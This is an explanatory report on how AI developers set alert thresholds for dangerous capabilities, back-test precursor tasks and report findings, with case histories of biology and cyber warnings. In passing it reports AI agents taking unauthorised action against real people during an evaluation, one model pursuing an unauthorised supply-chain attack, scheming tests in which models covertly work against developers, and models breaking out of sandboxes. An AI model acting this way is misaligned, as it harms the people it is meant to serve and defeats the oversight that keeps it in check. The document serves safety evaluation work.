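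Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person 40 hours. The developer tests every six months, needs three months to prepare safeguards and assumes an elicitation factor of 2. If capabilities double every four months, they grow by a factor of about 4.8 over those nine months. Multiplying this by the elicitation factor gives a buffer of about 9.5, so the alert has to go off when the model can complete tasks that take a person 4.2 hours. Each of the other rows in the table changes one input.

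| Change to the example | Buffer | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 4.2 hours |
| Capabilities double every 89 days | 17 | 2.4 hours |
| Capabilities double every 8 months | 4.4 | 9.2 hours |
| Tests every month | 4 | 10 hours |
| Six months to prepare safeguards | 16 | 2.5 hours |
| Elicitation factor of 7 | 33 | 1.2 hours |

These figures are only an illustration, since nobody has shown that any particular danger begins at 40-hour tasks. The 89-day doubling time is METR's January 2026 estimate for time horizons on software tasks since 2024.

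Both thresholds have to refer to the same success rate. METR's 80% horizons are roughly a fifth as long as its 50% horizons. If the developer defined the danger threshold by the 50% horizon but compared the 4.2-hour alert threshold with a model's 80% horizon, the alert would not go off until the 50% horizon had reached about 21 hours, when most of the buffer would be gone.

The interval is the only input that the developer chooses. The elicitation factor is probably the least certain input, because finding a better set-up establishes only a minimum value for it. The capability threshold may be just as uncertain. If the danger begins at 20 hours instead of 40, the alert threshold also halves.

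A factor of 2 looks low for inexpensive tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the token limit alone, from 2.5 million to 50 million per task, lengthens the 80% cyber horizon of the best models sevenfold, from about 2 hours to 14. AISI also found that the tokens a model needs rise roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a person. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are the closest to the dangerous capabilities. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a factor measured on today's model may be too small for its successor.

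### How AISI's growth estimate changed

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* publicised AISI's eight-month doubling time in December 2025. AISI revised it to 4.7 months only two months later. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and in May 2026 AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

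In the worked example, a developer who relied on the eight-month estimate of the doubling time would have set the alert at 9.2 hours. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a model just below that line could have a successor past the 40-hour threshold in a little over five months, before the next test at six months. The revision to the doubling time alone was enough to make a reasonable buffer too small.

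The faster estimate did not depend on any single model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI had much less evidence on long tasks. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, the longest took 12 hours, and few of the six had human timings. Mythos Preview had already saturated them. Applying this trend to a 40-hour threshold means extrapolating well past the longest task.

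Other estimates differ by about a factor of two. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the doubling time for offensive cyber tasks has been 5.7 months since 2024. That estimate comes from Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten professional security experts. AISI calculated 4.2 months from METR's software results at 80% reliability, whereas METR's own figure of 89 days is for 50% reliability and a slightly different period. With the other inputs unchanged, these estimates put the alert threshold between 2.4 and 6.7 hours.

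The doubling time also depends on how much compute the tests allow. For models released in the year before its mid-2026 study, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million. If the doubling time at the lower limit were still 4.7 months, it would be about 2.9 months at the higher one, although AISI did not publish that figure and the two studies cover different sets of models. A developer should take the doubling time and the elicitation factor from the same kind of test, because combining the slow growth seen in low-compute tests with the small elicitation factor of high-compute tests would make the buffer too small.

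Even if a doubling time is correct, it describes an average over many models, and a single release can be far above the trend. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on CyScenarioBench rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. If METR's success curve applied to this benchmark, that would be nearly a fivefold increase in time horizon, about as much as the worked example allows for nine months. This conversion is very rough, and on FrontierCyber, Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, it gives a threefold increase for medium challenges and a fifteenfold one for easy challenges. Still, a developer should check that its buffer is larger than the biggest jump it has seen between successive models. Even that may not be enough, since AISI had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer", as Engadget reports.

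### When to test again

Testing on fixed dates is the easiest for outsiders to check, but a developer may finish a much stronger model the week after a test. Developers can instead test when the model changes or when people start using it differently.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | Many small improvements that nobody noticed separately | A strong model finished soon after a test |
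| Rise in effective compute | A large training run, before it ends | Better use of a model after training |
| Jump on general benchmarks | Unexpected general progress, whatever the cause | Special training in the dangerous field |
| New tools or a larger token budget | Gains without any change to the model | Improvements that users make on their own |
| Saved version during training | Danger before the model leaves the laboratory | Gains from later training and tools |

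A calendar interval between tests should be shorter than is usual in other industries. After the Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget, although some of those analyses were less than a year old.

Effective compute made more sense as a trigger for testing when most progress came from larger training runs. In October 2024, AISI used training compute to help decide which systems to test, and accepted that this could miss some. The EU's AI Act likewise applies its strictest tier to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Neither measure changes when someone gives a finished model 20 times as many tokens. In AISI's tests, models only completed "The Last Ones" with a budget of at least 30 million tokens. As tokens become cheaper, more attackers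 can afford that many, so a large fall in price is also a reason to retest the same model.

Tests during training matter more as models become able to do harm before release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) warns that progress has outpaced several risk management practices, "especially with risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". AISI does not want to impose requirements on developers, but hopes that agreed practices will later inform formal standards.

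A test can be dangerous. During one of AISI's routine cyber evaluations, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why one of the models, Mythos 5, had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack (an attack on a target through software it relies on). Evaluators should therefore start with precursor tasks that need few resources, in a well-isolated environment, before giving a new model its full tools and a large budget.

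OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides development into research, use by employees and release to outsiders, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. In the research stage, frontier models train without live internet access. The reviews ensure that a model is checked before it gets access that creates new opportunities to do harm. But a stage can last for months, so the developer also needs to test the model during each stage.

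The safest rule is to test whenever any of the triggers occurs, and no later than the calendar date. That could require many tests, most of which would have to be light. In the worked example, monthly testing raises the alert threshold from 4.2 hours to 10. If the monthly test is a light one with an elicitation factor of 4 instead of 2, the threshold drops back to 5 hours and most of the benefit disappears. AISI is developing ways to predict results at large budgets from runs with smaller budgets, which would address this problem. It has also released a tool, optstop, that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough and continues where uncertainty is high.

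### The cost of a miss and of a false alarm

A lower alert threshold causes fewer misses and more false alarms. To compare them, let $p$ be the chance that a model is already so close to the danger that waiting for the next test would leave too little time. If the developer raises the alert, it wastes the cost of a false alarm, $F$, with probability $1-p$. If it doesn't, it suffers the cost of a miss, $M$, with probability $p$. Raising the alert is worthwhile when

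$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

Suppose a miss would cost $1 billion. If an alert leads only to a closer assessment, and a false alarm therefore costs $5 million, the alert is worthwhile at any probability above about 0.5%. If the alert delays a product, and a false alarm costs $500 million, the probability has to exceed 33%. The score that triggers an assessment should therefore be much lower than the score that triggers a delay.

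No value of $M$ is credible for a catastrophe, and a large enough one would justify an alert for every model, including today's harmless ones. The formula is more useful for comparing two thresholds, because the developer can then ask how many extra false alarms it would accept to reduce the chance of a miss by a given amount.

A developer might consider doubling times of three, four, six and eight months equally likely. Using the average would set the alert threshold at about 6 hours, which is too late if the true doubling time is three or four months. A threshold of 4.2 hours would be too late only if the doubling time is three months, and a threshold of 2.5 hours would be early enough in all four cases. Lowering the threshold from 4.2 to 2.5 hours therefore removes a 25% chance of a miss. If a miss costs $1 billion and a false alarm costs $5 million, this reduction in risk is worth up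 to 50 extra false alarms.

When dangerous models are rare, false alarms are common even with a good test. Suppose 2% of the models tested are close to having a dangerous capability, and the alert goes off for 95% of these and 20% of the others. About ten in every eleven alerts are then false. Staff see each delay and its cost, but they don't see the harm that an alert prevented, so nearly all the pressure is towards raising the threshold.

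A long run of false alarms is also weaker evidence that the alert is too sensitive than it would be for a smoke detector. Each new model is usually more capable than the last, so the eleventh model to set off the alert is closer to the danger than the first. A developer can guard against pressure to raise the threshold by recording the inputs it used to set its buffer and raising the threshold only when one of them changes. For example, it might now prepare safeguards faster, test more often, or have evidence that the danger begins at a higher level.

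### When models are already past the alert

Current models may already exceed the calculated alert. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6's measured time horizon of about 12 hours is nearly three times the 4.2 hours in the worked example. With an elicitation factor of 2, its real horizon would be 24 hours. At a doubling every four months, models would reach the 40-hour threshold in 2.9 months, slightly less than the time needed to prepare safeguards.

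Moving the alert to 15 hours, so that it could go off again, would not give the developer any more time. More frequent testing would not help enough, because even continuous testing would require an alert at 11.9 hours. Better elicitation would reduce the factor in the formula but would also raise the measured horizon by the same proportion. Having the safeguards ready would help, because with no preparation time and monthly tests, the alert could be as high as 16.8 hours. A developer in this position should start work on safeguards immediately and keep the old alert in force meanwhile.

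The developer also needs to test the target capability directly, or use the hardest substitute available, because the precursor tasks can no longer provide reassurance. Until such a test places the model below the capability threshold, the developer should treat the model as if it were above. OpenAI faced this situation in August 2026. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High in cybersecurity, but preliminary results for Astra were so strong that the company could not rule out the Critical level.

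This approach may restrict a harmless model for some time. The remaining option is to slow down. OpenAI reports that it has paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A pause gives the developer time to prepare for its own next model, but competitors' models can keep improving.

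## Testing a suite on past models and stating what a failure shows

An alert threshold is useful only if dangerous models would reach it. Evaluators can check this by running the precursor tasks and a test of the target capability on the same existing models, then working out whether the alert would have come in time. Forecasters call this a *back-test*. It requires some models that have the target capability, or at least pass the best available test of it. If no model has the capability yet, evaluators have to back-test against an easier capability as a stand-in.

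### A back-test on 22 models

Apollo Research back-tested the precursor tasks for scheming that it had written in May 2024. Some required a model to reason about itself, and others to keep track of what another person knew. In December 2024 it published tests of scheming itself, which measure whether a model covertly works against its developers or users after discovering that they want something different from its own goal. In July 2025 it compared the results of 22 models on both sets.

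Every task had an easy, a medium and a hard version, with fewer hints at each harder level. Apollo Research ran each version 100 times per model, so chance alone would rarely shift a score by more than about 10 percentage points.

The first check was whether scores fell as the tasks got harder. From easy to medium, they fell in 75.9% of the comparisons for the precursors and 55.3% for the scheming tests. They rose in about 8% of comparisons in each set, and the rest were ties. From medium to hard, ties became much more common because many models scored zero.

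The precursor scores had a correlation of 0.816 with an index of general ability, and the scheming scores had a correlation of 0.412, which was not statistically significant. If the calculation included all 22 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.92 for the precursors, and from about zero to 0.71 for the scheming tests. The correlation of 0.816 means that general ability accounted for about two thirds of the variation in precursor scores, so a developer could have learned much of what they showed from public benchmarks.

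A good alert threshold would support a claim such as "no model that averages only 0.3 on the precursors scores above 0.1 on scheming". Apollo Research tried ten thresholds for each set of tests, which gave 100 pairs of thresholds at each difficulty level. Some pairs had few misses, but often because the claim was almost trivially true, as when the scheming threshold was 0.85. When the precursor threshold was at least as high as the scheming threshold, many pairs produced misses. Apollo Research judged the error rates unacceptable for high-risk uses.

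If models acquire the precursor skills first, they should score higher on the precursors than on the scheming tests. This was mostly true of the easy and medium versions but not of the hard ones, which often required a single unexpected insight. Precursor scores were also poor linear predictors of scheming scores. The easy versions did best, but evaluators in 2024 could not have known they would.

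None of these analyses used release dates, so even perfect results would have shown only that capable models pass the precursors, not how many months earlier the first model passed them.

### When the target test also measures inclination

Apollo Research describes its analysis as less rigorous than a published paper and warns against drawing broad conclusions from one small suite. Its most important caveat is that the scheming tests don't separate a model's ability to scheme from its inclination to do so. Apollo Research had originally hoped that telling a model to pursue its goal at all costs would override the model's inclinations and leave only ability, but it gave up that hope in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*. A model that schemes in 70% of runs may be no better at scheming than one that schemes in 30%, because the difference could come entirely from inclination.

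This weakens some of the back-test's results more than others. A high scheming score shows that a model can scheme, at least in these simple settings, so a high-scoring model that failed the precursors is a real miss. A low score is much weaker evidence that a model can't scheme, since it may be able to and still not do it. Some apparent false alarms may therefore have been correct alerts, and some models that failed both tests may be uncounted misses. The caveat helps to explain the weak correlations, but it doesn't explain away the misses, and the true miss rate could be higher than the measured one.

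### Other back-tests

With 100 pairs of thresholds and only 22 models, some pairs will look good by luck. Evaluators can guard against this by choosing a threshold on older models and testing it on newer ones. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues used this approach in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025) to compare six ways of forecasting benchmark scores. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the oldest group and used it to predict scores in the second. They then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on.

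The best method first predicted a model's general ability from its release date, then used that to predict its benchmark score. Its typical error for leading models was about 8 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting the score directly from the date. The test was fairer than one that uses all the models at once, because each forecast relied only on models that were out at the time. But the six benchmarks covered subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, so the result is weak evidence about dangerous capabilities.

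Unlike these two back-tests, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) included models built so that they could never acquire the target capability. The models were tiny language models, and the target was the ability to continue a pattern that had appeared earlier in a text. The precursor was an internal measurement instead of a task. It recorded how strongly part of the model attended to the previous word or symbol. Researchers already knew that this mechanism comes before the ability.

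Howe trained 30 models that differed only in their random seed. In every one, the precursor reached its alert level before the ability appeared, with a median lead of 975 training steps, or about 15% of training. The time of the alert and the time the ability appeared had a rank correlation of 0.977. An alert based on the model's prediction error had the same correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps. The two alerts would look equally good in a back-test that reported only correlations, although the second gave almost no warning.

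None of the 15 models built to lack the ability set off the alert. Without changing the rule, Howe then applied it to new models with a different design or a different training language. It correctly predicted the ability's arrival in 19 of 20 cases.

The rule failed when Howe designed a training language in which the precursor was useful on its own. It then raised an alert for all ten models that could not acquire the target ability. Requiring an early change in behaviour as well as the internal signal removed these false alarms.

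These results come from a single author and cover one simple ability in models with only two layers. A developer of a leading model usually has one full training run to study, and no version built to lack the dangerous ability. Howe thinks developers could in principle build such versions at any scale, for example by leaving out the training data that the ability depends on. This seems affordable for smaller models at least, and would let developers measure how often a precursor gives a false alarm.

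Other recent work shows how easily results from a small set of models can mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, found that a trade-off visible among seven models did not persist in a larger set. It also repeated parts of its analysis leaving out each of nine organisations in turn, a useful check on whether one company's models produce the result. *PACE* (2026) selects cheap test questions to predict scores on expensive agent benchmarks. It used 14 models for calibration and described each with 100 features, so some features will fit by chance. The paper lists the small set of models as a limitation.

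For biological weapons, the best available substitute for the target test is an uplift trial. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using data from older models to fit a regression that predicts trial results from benchmark scores. Evaluators could then estimate the risk from a new model without running another trial. But each trial adds only a few models to the regression, so the estimate would remain rough for years.

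### What a failure is worth at a given miss rate

Suppose that other evidence, such as the trend in benchmark scores, puts the chance that a new model can take over the company network at 10%. Suppose also that 70% of models without this ability fail the precursor task. The value of a failure then depends on the miss rate $m$, the share of capable models that also fail:

$$P(\text{capable} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.1\,m}{0.1\,m + 0.9 \times 0.7}$$

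In a group of 1,000 such models, 100 have the dangerous capability and 900 do not, and 630 of the 900 fail the task. If the miss rate is 5%, five of the capable models also fail, so 0.8% of the 635 failing models are dangerous. If the miss rate is 40%, 40 capable models fail, and 6% of the 670 failing models are dangerous. In that case, a failure lowers the probability that a model is dangerous only from 10% to 6%.

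| Miss rate | Chance that a failing model is capable, if it was 10% before the test | The same, if it was 50% before the test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8% | 7% |
| 20% | 3% | 22% |
| 40% | 6% | 36% |
| 70% | 10% | 50% |

In the last row, capable models fail as often as harmless ones, so the result is not evidence either way. A pass is also weak evidence in this example. Even at a miss rate of 5%, a pass raises the chance that the model is dangerous only from 10% to 26%, because many harmless models pass too.

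The right-hand column matters more as models improve. A developer that considered the ability unlikely last year may now think it as likely as not. Failing the same task then leaves a much higher risk, so last year's conclusion no longer holds.

### How well anyone can know the miss rate

Only capable models can reveal a miss, and there are usually few of them. Suppose a back-test includes five capable models and all five pass the precursor. By the exact formula behind the rule of three, the true miss rate could still be as high as 45%, since all five would pass about 5% of the time at that rate ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$). With a miss rate that high, a failure would lower the chance of danger only from 10% to 7%.

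The 45% miss rate is an upper limit, not the best guess. An evaluator who began by treating every miss rate as equally likely would estimate it at one in seven, or 14%, after five passes. A failure would then lower the chance of danger to about 2%. But if one of the five capable models had failed the precursor, the upper limit would be 66%, and a failure might barely lower the chance of danger. Evaluators would need 59 capable models without a miss to show that the rate is below 5%.

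Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both completed "The Last Ones". Even if both had set off an alert based on the expert-level exercises, zero misses in two models would be compatible with a miss rate of 78%. Counting AISI's two versions of Mythos Preview separately would add little evidence, because they are so similar that one would probably pass whenever the other did. The same applies to several models from one developer that share training data and methods.

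A back-test that includes models far above the capability threshold can make a precursor look better than it is. On METR's success curve, a model that has just reached a 50% chance at the target task fails a precursor a quarter as long 23% of the time. A model with a time horizon four times longer fails the same precursor only 8% of the time. Early warning depends on the miss rate for the first dangerous models, but strong later models are the easiest to find for a back-test. Evaluators should therefore report the weakest capable models separately.

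### How false reassurance arises

Evaluators can become overconfident by running several similar tests. Suppose a model fails five precursor tasks, each with a miss rate of 40% and each failed by 70% of harmless models. If the results were independent, the five failures would lower the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to 0.7%, slightly lower than after failing one task with a miss rate of 5%. If the tasks were so similar that a model always passed or failed them together, the chance would be 6%, the same as after one failure.

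Even a little dependence between the tasks removes most of the benefit of using several. Suppose one model in ten, capable or not, fails all five tasks because of something the tasks share, such as an awkward format, while the overall failure rate for each task stays the same. The chance of danger after five failures is then about 5%, one percentage point lower than after a single failure.

Treating a failure as proof that the ability is absent also gives false reassurance. Barnett and Thiergart hold that tests can establish only a lower bound on what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform certain dangerous tasks, because results depend so heavily on the examples and prompts used. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) considers current tests insufficient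 to rule out a given harmful capability.

Company reports have often claimed more than their evidence supports. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, objects that companies seldom explain why their scores indicate safety. For instance, OpenAI argued that its models did not do well enough on professional-level cyber exercises to be dangerous. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what score would have changed its conclusion.

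With Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that its version of the LAB-Bench biology test had become too easy to serve as a "valid rule-out evaluation". Stein-Perlman notes that Anthropic left this out of its report on the next generation, Claude 4, and said only that its models were below the threshold. He grants that some such decisions may be justified, and mainly objects that the companies don't explain them. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) similarly criticizes AI companies for testing narrow tasks and then making sweeping claims.

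A sound back-test can also become outdated when training methods change. Pimpale and colleagues did not account for models that use more computing power while answering, and they warn that their forecasts may therefore be too conservative, in which case an alert based on them would come late. They also validated their method on ordinary benchmarks before using it to predict scores in software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research, where its errors could be larger.

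Howe tested such changes and found that halving either of two basic training settings more than doubled the gap between the alert and the ability's appearance. In these models, the alert came about 84% of the way through the time the ability took to appear, so a method that made them learn faster would shorten the warning.

In another set of experiments, Howe used models that first memorise their training examples and learn the general rule much later. A monitor tuned to avoid false alarms gave a median of 10,400 steps of warning under the original training method. Under a changed method, the warning time fell sharply because the change disrupted the features that had kept false alarms low. A simpler monitor still worked after the change but was more prone to false alarms. This is a problem for developers, who have every reason to prefer the monitor with fewer false alarms. They should at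 least repeat a back-test after any major change in how they train their models, and should not rely on the old miss rate until they have done so.

### Three ways to word a finding

Suppose a model has failed the precursor tasks for the network attack. Its evaluators could report the result in several ways:

| Wording | What it would require | Does the failure justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| "The model cannot take over a network." | Proof that every capable model would have passed | No |
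| "The model is unlikely to be able to take over a network." | A starting probability, a measured miss rate and the failure rate of harmless models | Only if the evaluators have these figures |
| "We found no evidence that the model is more dangerous than earlier models." | Results for the earlier models in the same set-up | Yes, but the model could still be dangerous |

Apollo Research has used versions of the last two. According to OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, the model did well at reasoning about other people's beliefs in question-and-answer tests, but lacked strong abilities to reason about itself or others when it had to act on that reasoning. Apollo Research concluded that the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. The conclusion may well have been right, since catastrophic scheming requires much more than these tasks did. But the evidence came from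 the precursors that did badly in the back-test a year later, and in 2024 nobody had estimated their miss rate. The evidence supported little more than the statement that GPT-4o had done badly on certain tasks.

Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its findings on each model, and their wording has gradually changed. In late 2025, Apollo still called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2 unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming. In February 2026, it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In its reports on GPT-5.5 in April and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, it wrote that it had found no evidence of substantially higher risk than in the models it used for comparison. The newer wording fits Apollo's growing doubts about the available tests. In September 2026, it reported that its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had told the US Senate that tools for detecting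 misaligned AI are degrading.

The comparative wording is easier to defend, but what it shows depends on what the earlier models could do. GPT-5.5 was compared with models including GPT-5.3-Codex, which Apollo Research had found to be nearly perfect on its tests of sabotaging AI research, and better than people. Finding that GPT-5.5 is no more capable of sabotage than GPT-5.3-Codex is therefore no evidence that it lacks the ability. Stein-Perlman makes the same point about Anthropic's statements that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, a model that Anthropic thought might be dangerous.

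Comparing new models only with the latest ones can also hide a slow rise in risk. If each release is 20% riskier than the one before, few evaluators would call any single increase substantial, but after five releases the risk is about two and a half times as high. Evaluators can avoid this by including the same old model in every comparison.

The most informative wording gives the result together with the record of the test. For the network attack, with invented figures, it might read as follows:

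> The model failed all 20 valid attempts at the precursor task, with its refusals removed and a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. In a back-test, none of five capable models failed this task, so the task's miss rate is probably around 14% but could be as high as 45%. Before the test, the evaluators put the chance that the model can take over the network at 10%. They now put it at 2%, or 7% if the miss rate is 45%. The estimate applies to this version of the model and these tools.

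Readers who disagree with the starting figure of 10% can work out their own answer. Readers also need to know what access the evaluators had. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave this out, along with the evaluators' backgrounds and conflicts of interest.

Quantifying the remaining risk also helps a developer decide whether to keep testing. In the earlier example, where a miss costs $1 billion and a closer assessment costs $5 million, the assessment is worthwhile if the probability is above about 0.5%. The remaining risk here is 2%, so the developer should run the full network range even though the model failed the precursor.

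## Whether warnings came in time in biology and cyber

A warning comes in time if safeguards are ready when the dangerous capability arrives. Nobody can observe that moment, so the table uses the nearest recorded date, which is when a developer decided that a model had, or might have, reached a capability threshold. Lead time here is the time from the alert to that decision.

| Developer and model | First alert | Evidence behind it | Threshold decision | Lead time | Safeguards ready? |
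|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent (biology) | 25 February 2025 | Biology tests on an earlier model | Treated as High, July 2025 | Nearly 5 months | Yes, by OpenAI's account |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (biology) | February 2025 | An earlier model's gains on stand-in tasks | ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, May 2025 | About 3 months | For customers, but not for contractors |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro (cyber) | By late 2025 | Early warning tests | Below the critical level | Still open | Alert requires a response plan |
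| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex (cyber) | By 23 January 2026 | Public notice from the chief executive | Treated as High, 5 February 2026 | At least 13 days | For customers, but not in every internal test |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview (cyber) | No formal alert | None | No formal threshold, April 2026 | Unknown | Not tied to a threshold |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (cyber) | 7 August 2026 | Internal tests and expert assessment | Critical, 1 September 2026 | 25 days | No, so OpenAI paused some work |
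| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 (novel weapons) | No defined alert | Exercise with expert teams | Below the threshold, November 2026 | Still open | Threshold not reached |

The biology warnings came months ahead, and both companies used the time. The warning that Astra might be Critical came after the model had been built but before the necessary controls existed.

### Months of notice in biology

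OpenAI started looking for early signs of danger in biology with GPT-4. In its study *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, the expert participants used a research version of the model that didn't refuse dangerous questions. The study measured risk as how much more people could do with the model than with existing resources.

The first alert in the table came a year later with Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) rates it Medium because it could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat. But several tests indicated that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, which would raise their rating to High. OpenAI expected its models to reach that threshold soon and increased its spending on safeguards. Most of the tests were question sets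 on laboratory work, so this is a fair example of precursor tasks providing early warning.

In June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) announced that upcoming models would reach High. OpenAI had already put early versions of the safeguards on o3, which it still placed below the threshold. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk* (2025) quotes Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, as expecting some of o3's successors to reach High. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for users, as High. It also treated the reasoning model in OpenAI's *GPT-5* as High.

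Five months may not have been enough on its own. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the safeguards built on more than a year of work, which means much of the preparation came before the February alert. The safeguards included two automated monitors on all of the product's traffic. In a deliberately difficult test, the second monitor caught 84% of the answers it was meant to catch.

It is harder to tell whether everything was ready. *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on the release, objects that OpenAI did not say whether it had the security controls required for a High model. It adds that the standard is too vague for outsiders to check such a claim anyway.

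Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, did not need Anthropic's stricter ASL-3 safeguards. But it had improved on tasks that stand in for weapons work, and Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company began building the safeguards in anticipation of its next models. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these safeguards and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under the lower standard.

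The safeguards had a large gap from the start. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarises Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access, and most could hold open-ended conversations. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging.

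Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and staff read the 62 high-risk ones that came from neither its own teams nor deliberate safety testing and found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the vendors. The warning had come in time, but for 11 months a determined person might still have got around the safeguards it led to.

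### Shorter notice in cyber

In July 2025, OpenAI's cyber tests gave little warning of the capabilities that followed. OpenAI simulated the network of a small online retailer and ran 30 attempts under each of three conditions: no help, a rough plan, and part of the solution written in code. No model completed the attack without help or with the plan. Without help, the models found the servers but struggled to get further. ChatGPT agent, o3 and o4-mini succeeded only with the partial code, and OpenAI saw minimal difference between ChatGPT agent and the older models.

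Seven months later, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. CISO Marketplace's *OpenAI Signals Imminent Cybersecurity High Threshold as GPT-5.2-Codex Transforms Defensive Security* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman announced on 23 January that the company would reach High soon. That gave the public about two weeks' warning, although OpenAI's staff presumably knew earlier. Someone looking only at the July scores would have expected reaching High to take much longer.

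Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro have already triggered Google's formal alert. Neither model reached the critical level, and it is too early to tell whether the alerts were false alarms.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for weapons and for automated research, but it seems to have had no formal threshold for cyberattacks when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic has since used cyber tiers, and thezvi reports that it placed Mythos 5.2 below Tier 2, which covers fully autonomous operations with novel attack methods. However, thezvi discusses this placement separately from the tests under the policy.

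A company can protect a model well without a formal threshold, but it is then hard to judge a warning afterwards, because nobody specified in advance what it was supposed to warn of. The clearest public evidence about Mythos Preview came from AISI's exercises and network ranges, but AISI does not decide when Anthropic has to act.

### From doubt to Critical in 25 days

OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, the day after it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI based this conclusion on internal tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments. It immediately paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

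Much of OpenAI's infrastructure was not ready. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs were still on hold. OpenAI had previously focused its monitoring on internal coding agents and its largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Extending the monitoring took computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used.

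The High rating in February could count as a warning of Critical, which would make the lead time almost seven months. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for customers with each launch during that period. But a Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI built many of those only after the August alert and managed the risk partly by slowing down.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared the model Critical. The declaration relied on several kinds of evidence, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets out two days later:

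| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering programs without source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking out of software modelled on OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Irregular's attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular's hardest challenges within that set | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the model had memorized some of the answers. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra did much better than Sol on these too, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

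The most direct evidence came from experts who had Astra attack real products in a laboratory. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra broke out of a widely used browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the normal defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours.

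The warning about Astra came from both tests and expert judgement, and the strongest evidence came from attacks close to the target capability. OpenAI had retired the older capture-the-flag exercises that had helped it assess High capability because models now solved nearly all of them, which meant the results could reveal little about Critical capability.

The evidence still falls a little short of the definition. One way to reach Critical is to find and exploit flaws in *many* hardened critical systems, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Declaring the threshold reached was reasonable given the browser and operating-system results, but another careful company could have stayed at "cannot rule out" on the same evidence.

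### Doubt as the trigger

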